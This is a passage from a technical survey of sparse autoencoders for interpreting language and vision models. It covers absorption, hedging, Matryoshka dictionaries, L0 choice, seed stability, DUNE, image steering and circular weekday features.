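The narrow latents that splitting produces are easy to find. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent looks intact but fails to fire on some tokens it should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short".

A separate latent for the word "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. That component is only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed that component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

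A small calculation shows how sparsity produces this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S", and let c, at right angles to it, stand for everything else about "short". The vector for "short" is p + c, and the vector for some other S word is just p. A dictionary with latents along p and c has a penalty of 2λ on "short". Here is a cheaper pair:

| | Encoder weights | Direction | Reading on p | Reading on p + c |
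|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | p − c | p | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | √2 c | (p + c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both words are still reconstructed exactly, and the penalty on "short" falls to 1.41λ. Merging "French" with "legal text" required an extra latent because each also occurs alone, but this merger requires none because c never occurs without p. Absorption therefore requires a hierarchy, in which the broad feature is present whenever the narrow one is.

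Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of width or L0 removed it. Absorption matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, say for deception, because a few strong examples won't show where the latent fails to fire, and finding those failures requires a labelled list of cases.

### Hedging

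In a narrow dictionary, if two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent takes in part of the other feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this problem hedging and traced it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose p stands for "dog" and c for "Labrador", again at right angles. A quarter of the dogs are Labradors, represented by p + c, and the rest are other breeds, represented by p alone. The dictionary has only one latent for all of them. If it points along p, the average squared error is 0.25, all of it from the Labradors. Tilting it to point along p + 0.3c lowers the average to 0.17, but the latent now represents every dog slightly wrongly. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent fires no more often than the one along p.

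Any correlation between features can cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old directions had lost components along the new ones. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found some hedging at every width, though far more at 4,096 latents and below. In one case they added a single latent, which came to track CSS files (style sheets for web pages). The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute mainly used to link such files.

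### Matryoshka dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens and hedging gets worse as it narrows, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, combine several widths in one dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of nested dictionaries:

L = Σₘ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, and βₘ is the weight of level m. A dictionary of 32,768 latents might have levels at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768.

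Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" is not. The smallest level then has to reconstruct the word "short" without its dedicated latent, and it does so poorly if the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, which discourages absorption. But the smallest level is also a very narrow dictionary, so it hedges, as other narrow dictionaries do.

In a standard Matryoshka SAE, every βₘ is 1. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the inner levels smaller weights. They reasoned that absorption gives the broad latent's encoder a negative amount of the narrow feature and hedging gives it a positive amount, so the two might cancel. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward from the outermost level (1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32) beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on probing, splitting and a test of whether removing one class's latents leaves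 other classes alone. It still did well on absorption. Higher inner weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations. The researchers could not fully explain this, because that test should measure much the same thing as the test of removing one class.

Hierarchical training also raises the reconstruction error. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. On GPT-2 it explained 87.6 percent of the variance, compared with 89.2 percent for plain TopK at the same width and L0, so it left about 15 percent more variance unexplained. This loss is modest if broad concepts are the ones of interest.

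### Setting L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some L0 values are incorrect, whereas researchers usually present L0 as a trade-off in which a sparser dictionary is easier to read and a denser one more accurate. They trained SAEs at three L0 settings on artificial activations generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it recovered many of them and mixed up others. At 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features.

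The cause resembles hedging, except that the dictionary has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total. Mixing features also lowers the error. With only 5 active latents, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. The standard way to compare SAE designs is to plot error against L0, which here would have led to rejecting the correct dictionary. The researchers expect odd results in language models too, such as a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

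Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the choice of L0 has to be checked indirectly. One proposed check is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions in the dictionary, because latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features have more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few latents also worked best near that value. On Gemma, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

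By that standard, most public dictionaries are too sparse, including those in Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2. But the best L0 depends on what one measures. In the first-letter study, single latents matched letters most cleanly at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Different latents may also need different settings. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs seemed to have become purer, while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs.

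The result also depends on whether L0 is lowered or raised during training. In the artificial data, training that lowered L0 from 20 to 11 found the right features. Training that raised it from 2 to 11 never fully recovered, probably because the mixed directions had already settled into a low-error arrangement.

### Dead latents and dense latents

Resampling and AuxK revive latents after they have died. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to keep them from dying. They noticed that in ordinary SAEs the dot product of a latent's encoder weights eᵢ and its direction dᵢ is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. They therefore fix it at 1:

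eᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ (1 − aᵢ · dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²

Training adjusts aᵢ freely, and the second term corrects its product with dᵢ to 1. An input that consists only of dᵢ then gives a reading of 1 before the constant and the cut-off are applied. The encoder can still cancel interference. For example, the weights (1, −0.75), which earlier measured feature A without feature B, have a product of 1 with A's direction.

About 20 percent of the latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, and aligned training reduced this to almost none. It also lowered reconstruction error on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B at every sparsity tested, and made dictionaries from different random starts more alike. The aligned SAEs were consistently better at removing spurious correlations on Pythia, but slightly worse on Gemma when L0 was 110 or less. Both models are small, so the gains at larger scale are unknown. Aligned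 training doesn't rule out absorption, since both latents in the "short" table already have a product of 1.

Dense latents are active on a large share of positions. Dorrell cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found latents in Gemma 2 SAEs that fired on 10 to 50 percent of tokens and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs arise because strengths can't be negative, so a quantity that varies above and below a middle value needs one latent for each side. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative strengths. Dorrell proves that, with a small penalty, a single quantity gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often.

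A dense latent with an opposite partner may therefore represent something real that isn't sparse. McDougall and colleagues discouraged such latents during training, and *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does so with a penalty on each activation that increases with how often the latent fires. But if the model uses the quantity that a dense latent would represent, the dictionary has to spread it over other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

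### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Another way to test a dictionary is to train it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

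| Language model | Latents | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents were poor, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was unrelated. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another would find. The overlap between dictionaries fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training.

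Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to find out which latents recur. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent. On average, a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the runs. Their test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only directions and ignores the encoder.

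The unstable latents mattered little individually. They fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower frequency. They were more consistent as a group, because the unstable directions from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. Different sets of directions can cover the same region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

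The design of the SAE also affects agreement:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 dictionary is much more stable than a TopK one of similar accuracy, but it uses nearly three times as many latents per token. JumpReLU matches TopK's best accuracy and is more stable. Song and colleagues (2025), however, reported that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ones in the settings they chose. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

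### Is there a right dictionary to find?

Song and colleagues treat consistency across training runs as a goal for SAEs, because an explanation built from latents that vanish on retraining is hard to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make SAEs more consistent by pooling the latents from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most, and training the result briefly. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed nearly as well, but making it takes several training runs.

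Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025) reported high stability across training runs for archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to a mixture of typical data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that these runs began with identical directions, so they agreed before training started. With random starts, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries fell only to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for plain TopK. Shared starting points may also inflate agreement between SAEs in the first Gemma Scope, since its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

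Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken as the model's own list of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that latents are not canonical units, because they change with dictionary size. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) add that a concept that spans several dimensions can be described by many equally valid sets of directions.

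Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most K features, all combinations of K features occur, and the strengths can be recovered from the vector. They prove that any dictionary with fewer entries than there are features must use at least 2K entries for some vectors if it still rebuilds every vector exactly. They compare this to a language with a word for "sidewalk-tree" but none for "tree". Speakers would have to describe a lone tree as a "sidewalk-tree" with "no sidewalk", which takes more words than "tree".

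They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features will recover the most common ones. The guarantee is weak because, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², covering ten times as many features takes about a hundred times as many latents, although results in simulations were much better. As the theory predicts, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a classic method without sparsity, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15 percent.

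As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the agreement between seeds disappeared, although many latents still received plausible descriptions. The SAEs' shared training objective is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement, and the stable latents evidently reflect something the model learned.

The objective determines what happens to hierarchies, and the two theories of 2026 reach different results because they restrict activity differently. Dorrell proves that a dictionary at its optimum can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "Labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. Under the L1 penalty he uses, two such latents always incur a larger penalty than one merged latent. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents to k, so a second latent adds no penalty until the limit is reached. They prove that a large enough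 dictionary recovers both latents, and they found 114,762 such parent-and-child pairs in one SAE with 131,072 latents, including "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". The role of the limit fits their finding that a higher k brought back the missing broad latents.

The evidence so far suggests that most runs find a common core of features, while the rest vary from run to run. Recurrence is therefore better used to assess individual latents than to judge the whole dictionary. A latent that does not recur may still be meaningful, but it needs more support from other tests.

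### A working procedure

The following order avoids the mistakes that are hardest to undo.

1. **List the concepts the dictionary has to separate,** and collect labelled examples of a few broad and a few narrow ones.
2. **Train at two or three widths.** Choose the smallest that separates the narrow concepts. If the broad ones matter too, try a Matryoshka SAE with reduced inner weights.
3. **Try a range of L0 values, starting high.** Look for the point below which the directions suddenly become more alike, check it against probes on the labelled examples, and stay above it.
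4. **Don't stop when the error levels off.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens the reconstruction was already close, but only 2 percent of latents strictly matched. At 50 million, 29 percent did. A short run is enough for someone who needs only the reconstruction.
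5. **Repeat the final run with at least one other random start,** and record for each latent whether it recurs. More training won't make all of them recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.
6. **Check the important latents for gaps** on the labelled examples, including common words that might have latents of their own.

These measurements are cheap to log along the way:

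| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause and response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that never fire | Keeps growing | Dead latents: use AuxK or aligned training |
| How often each latent fires | Above 10 percent of tokens | Dense latent: look for an opposite partner before removing it |
| Average similarity between directions | Jumps as L0 falls | L0 too low: raise it and retrain from the start |
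| Encoder weights times direction, per latent | Near zero | Probably an artefact: don't rely on its description |
| Recall on labelled examples | Misses cluster on particular words | Absorption: raise L0 or use a Matryoshka SAE |
| Old directions after adding latents | Lose components along the new ones | Hedging: widen the dictionary |
| Pairs in which one latent fires only with another (L1 SAEs) | Appear on new text but not on training text | Text unlike the training data: retrain or fine-tune |

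The last check comes from Dorrell's theory. An SAE for GPT-2 had no such pairs among 3,700 latents on text like its training data, but such pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that marked French loan words in English fired almost everywhere in French, so its old description no longer applied.

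## Sparse dictionaries for vision models

Researchers can train an SAE on an image model much as they would on a language model, because both compute activation vectors. The main differences are where the vectors come from and how people check what the latents mean.

### From tokens to patches

A vision model produces one activation vector per patch or grid position, so a latent has many strengths for one image. Overlaying these strengths on the image gives a heat map of where the latent fires. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels. The version that most of these studies use produces 261 vectors per image: 256 for patches, one for the CLS token and four for registers, which are extra tokens with no position in the image.

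Neighbouring patches often show the same stretch of sky or fur, so using every patch increases computation more than variety. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) kept ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations because most positions, such as those in the background, have only weak activations.

People can judge a set of images at a glance, whereas a token usually makes sense only with its surrounding text. But heat maps of where a latent fires are easy to misread. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found some that they call "Elsewhere" latents. One fires across a photograph of a rabbit except on the rabbit. It stops firing if the rabbit is removed, even though its heat map looks like a background detector's. The cause of a latent's firing may lie outside the area the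 heat map highlights, because attention lets every patch's vector carry information about the rest of the image. Elsewhere latents were among the three most important for several ImageNet classes.

Some latents have no useful heat map. Hundreds fired only on the registers, and those that Fel, Wang and colleagues inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting.

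### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of curve-detecting neurons, each tuned to a different orientation. Gorton trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers, then tested the latents on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those the neurons were tuned to.

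These latents show that the layer carries information about the in-between orientations, but not that the network treats each one as a separate feature. A mixture of two neighbouring curve neurons would also respond most to an orientation between theirs.

The SAEs also divided several neurons that had been hard to label:

| Neuron | What it responds to | What the related latents respond to |
|---|---|---|
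| conv2d1, 44 | A mixture that earlier researchers could not classify | Brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, striped textures |
| mixed3b, 376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | Boundaries in general; boundaries with fur |
| mixed3b, 359 | Curves in two very different orientations | Each curve separately; both curves |

Gorton suspected that the leftover "both curves" latent was a fault in the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The latent's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose. This is consistent with a fault in the SAE, but an L1 penalty encourages splitting whether or not the network distinguishes the two curves. A later neuron that uses one curve without the other would be better evidence.

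Gorton presents these as chosen examples and does not estimate how many neurons divide this cleanly. Another problem is that the mixed3b SAE covered only one of the parallel branches that make up each of InceptionV1's later layers. A follow-up found that many features are spread across branches, though curve detectors were among the least spread out.

### Scoring a latent by its images

If a latent has one meaning, the images that activate it should resemble one another. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into a monosemanticity score:

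MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate vision model. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but a latent that rarely fires could not then score near 1, as many do.)

They trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 at every layer they tested. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in SAEs with as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 in SAEs 64 times as wide. A wider dictionary is more likely to contain one excellent latent, so the figures for whole dictionaries are more informative. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same width as the layer, about 90 percent of latents scored higher than the original neurons. Overall, scores rose as the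 SAE widened to four times the layer's width, then fell.

The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 exaggerates the difference people would see. Suppose 1 percent of images resemble one another with similarity 0.8, and all other pairs have similarity 0. A latent that fires equally on those images and on no others scores 0.8. A neuron with activation 1 on those images and 0.5 on the rest scores about 0.0003, even though its top images are the same. Neurons that take both positive and negative values often have this pattern after rescaling. The score therefore measures how sparsely a unit fires as well as how close it comes to having a single meaning.

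The gap is smaller when the score uses only the top images. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used the 100 ImageNet images that activated each unit most strongly, on DINOv2 instead of CLIP. Neurons scored 36 out of 100, and two SAEs of the same types as Pach and colleagues' scored 51 and 52.

Pach and colleagues also showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The answers agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two units had similar scores and 94 percent when their scores were far apart. This supports the score as a summary of a unit's top images but doesn't test it on images that activate the unit less strongly. Greater sparsity also reduced the variance explained, from 66.8 percent with 20 active latents allowed to 31.3 percent with only one.

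### Steering what a model sees

LLaVA is a chat model that receives images through CLIP. Pach and colleagues placed an SAE between the two and fixed one latent at a chosen value on every image token. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a "pencil" latent, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. For an image of knives beside strawberries, setting a "knife" latent to negative values made LLaVA describe the knives as wooden utensils and then omit them, while it still mentioned the strawberries.

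They also steered 1,000 latents on the blank image, asking the model for a one-word description each time. Steering raised the average similarity between that word and the latent's top images from 0.212 to 0.259, about two-thirds of the way to 0.283, the average for correct pairs of images and class names. The latents evidently influence the language model, even though it was not trained with the SAE.

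### Tying directions to real data

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space, including where no image produces activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict them to mixtures of real activation vectors:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is the centre of a cluster of activation vectors, and C typically has 32,000 rows. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. Λ allows each row of D, which is one of the dictionary's directions, to differ slightly from that average. Training adjusts W and Λ and leaves C fixed.

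Stability here is the average cosine similarity between the directions from two runs, paired to make that average as high as possible. On DINOv2, it was 0.542 for a TopK SAE and 0.927 for the archetypal SAE. The two explained nearly the same share of the variance, 89.5 and 89.3 percent respectively.

That gain is probably overstated because the runs shared their starting directions, as Brzozowski and Chung pointed out. When Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2 with their own settings, the archetypal SAE scored 0.87 and TopK 0.81. Most of the original gap disappeared because TopK scored much higher than before.

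The method has other advantages that don't depend on comparing runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching latent aligned with each class direction in an image classifier. For a ResNet with 32,000 latents, the average similarity was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the best archetypal version. They also tested whether single latents could detect each object in collages of four. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81 percent with TopK to 94 percent with the archetypal method. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would score 56 to 80 percent, so TopK's 81 percent is weaker than it looks.

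### Splitting a neuron without losing anything

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", divides the existing neurons instead of learning a new dictionary. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. DUNE uses this sum to identify which earlier neurons caused each strong response.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, 1, 1) from earlier neurons that respond to fur, strings and bright light. A dog gives these earlier neurons the values (1, 0, 1), so they contribute 2, 0 and 1. A violin gives them the values (0, 2, 1), and they contribute 0, 2 and 1. DUNE collects such contributions for the inputs that excite the neuron most and groups similar ones. It then assigns each weight to the group that relies on it, and shares out weights that no group dominates:

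| Unit | Incoming weights | Value on the dog | Value on the violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Dog subunit | (2, 0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value, so the network's output does not change. The grouping determines the number of subunits, and a neuron with only one group is not split.

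Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with SAEs on DINOv2, giving each method about eight times as many units as the layer has neurons. In this table, coherence is the similarity of a unit's top 100 images, and predictability is the correlation between its activation and a prediction from a one-concept label. All values are percentages:

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | ImageNet accuracy | Variance explained |
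|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE leads clearly in coherence but only narrowly in predictability, and on a second vision transformer the archetypal SAE was slightly more predictable. When three vision-language models judged which sets of images were more coherent, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF, a classic factorisation method that explained only 57 percent of the variance.

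DUNE's perfect reconstruction follows from the arithmetic, and the original neurons have this property too. DUNE gives up sparsity to achieve it. Most of its roughly 6,000 subunits are active at once, some with negative values, whereas most of the SAEs represent a patch with about 20 latents. DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so a feature spread over ten neurons may appear as ten subunits. It is better suited to explaining a particular neuron than to listing what is in an image.

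DUNE did well at removing an object from a caption. Bağcı and colleagues found the subunits that made a captioning model more likely to say that an object was present, then suppressed them. These settings removed the object from a similar share of captions:

| Units suppressed | Captions without the object | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |
| Matching Pursuit latents | 53% | 60% |
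| Original neurons | 55% | 41% |

For some SAEs here, reconstruction error damages the captions before any steering. Inserting the archetypal SAE's reconstruction alone removed a fifth of the other objects from the captions.

### Editing images as they form

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it, usually over several steps. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which can do this in one step. They trained on the changes that four of its transformer blocks made to a 16 × 16 grid of vectors across 1.5 million prompts. The SAEs still reconstructed activations well when the model took four steps, and even when applied to SDXL, the slower model from which Turbo derives.

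Each latent has a strength at every grid position, so a user can switch it on in one part of the picture. To test this, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, then transferred the most distinctive latents from one object to the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, latents brought the picture closer to the intended result than neurons or whole activation vectors did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deletion, where the object sometimes moved instead of disappearing. One block mattered most for objects and details, and another for colour, material and style.

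This method needs an image of the desired result to choose latents. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a latent from a text query instead. It embeds each latent's 64 strongest image patches with SigLIP 2, averages the embeddings, and picks the latent whose average is closest to the query's embedding. Searching for "red dress" can return a latent for dresses in general, so it subtracts the embedding of "dress" first.

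Across 1,000 edits, a single latent from the best dictionary achieved 78 to 86 percent (depending on the generator) of the improvement achieved by a direction computed using the target image's own activations. SigLIP 2 both selected the latents and scored the edits, which may inflate the result. Subtracting the object's embedding improved the edits with every dictionary but did not consistently protect the rest of the picture from changes. Xu and colleagues suggest the protection is inconsistent because they choose a latent by what activates it, while how far an edit spreads depends on how the latent's direction affects later layers.

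Steering can also be applied to the encoding of the prompt. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes an SAE trained on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Its latents are tied to words in the prompt, so they can't be selected by position in the picture.

### What carries over from language models

The vision results support several of the language findings. Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. In an extreme case, one of Xu and colleagues' SAEs explained 99.97 percent of the variance but used only 1.5 percent of its latents. Dense latents appear in both kinds of model. Three of DINOv2's latents fired across the whole dataset and tracked whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

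DUNE's advantage transfers less well to language models. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, and reconstruction was again exact. On the Gemma layer they studied most closely, DUNE was best at predicting how strongly a unit would fire, but some SAEs and transcoders beat it on the other three standard interpretability tests. Its ranking varied between layers and models, and changed when they counted only stronger activations as "active".

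Fel, Wang and colleagues found that the directions in their DINOv2 dictionary were more alike than random ones, and took this as a sign that sparse, nearly perpendicular directions don't fully describe the model. But they used an archetypal SAE, whose restriction on the directions itself makes them more alike. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the stable rank, which roughly measures how many dimensions the directions span, was 6 for the archetypal dictionary and 142 for TopK. Their stronger evidence is that DINOv2's own activation vectors for the patches of a single image form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers remove the information about position.

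## Concepts that do not fit a single direction

A latent has a single direction, so it can represent only whether something is present and how strongly. That is enough for Arabic script or a pencil, but not for some other concepts.

Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly round a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees. A latent that points at Monday has an activation of cos 51.4° = 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so its strength can't be used to distinguish them. A single latent can also be ambiguous for a continuous quantity such as temperature. If it fires more strongly for hotter weather, a weak activation could mean either that the weather is cold or that the text barely mentions the weather.

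Pairings of concepts are even harder to represent with single directions. One picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. If each picture's activation vector is the sum of the latent directions for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", the two pictures have the same vector.

### When a feature needs several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in one or more dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

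- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, because the two coordinates are independent. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, because a poodle has a value of zero on every other breed's axis. Points spread around a unit circle are neither. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two are not independent. The points are not a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two of them.

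Real activations fit these definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. A feature with a high separability index and a low mixture index is more likely to be irreducible.

### Circles for weekdays and months

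To find such features, Engels and colleagues started from ordinary SAEs. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages two latents from firing together, so an SAE would cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents whose directions overlap. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the axes of greatest variation.

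In GPT-2, the weekdays formed a circle in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday circle ranked 9th on the two scores combined, the month circle 28th, and the year circle 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so its circles are readable but evidently don't enable it to do this arithmetic.

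For Mistral and Llama, they fitted a probe that maps the activation vector at the weekday's token to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here α is the number of the day. They then moved the point to a different day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Two coordinates are therefore nearly enough to represent the day in this calculation.

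The plane from the SAE's latents worked almost as well as the fitted plane. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in the SAE's plane put the old answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When both layer-8 planes were applied to layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

Points between the days on the circle also have meaning. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" falls closer to Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" falls closer to Sunday. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

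### Seven latents round a circle

Suppose a dictionary has seven latents, one for each day of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 starting at 0 degrees. It has to represent every point on the circle with one active latent at a time. The nearest latent fires, so each covers an arc of 51.4 degrees. A point 15 degrees past Monday activates the Monday latent with strength cos 15° = 0.97 and leaves the others at zero. Someone who read the top examples for each latent would find seven entries, "Monday" to "Sunday", and no sign that the network represents the day of the week as one variable.

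The squared error for a point at angle δ from its latent is sin²δ. Averaged round the circle, it falls as latents are added:

| Latents | Arc each covers | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18.2% |
| 7 | 51.4° | 6.4% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% |

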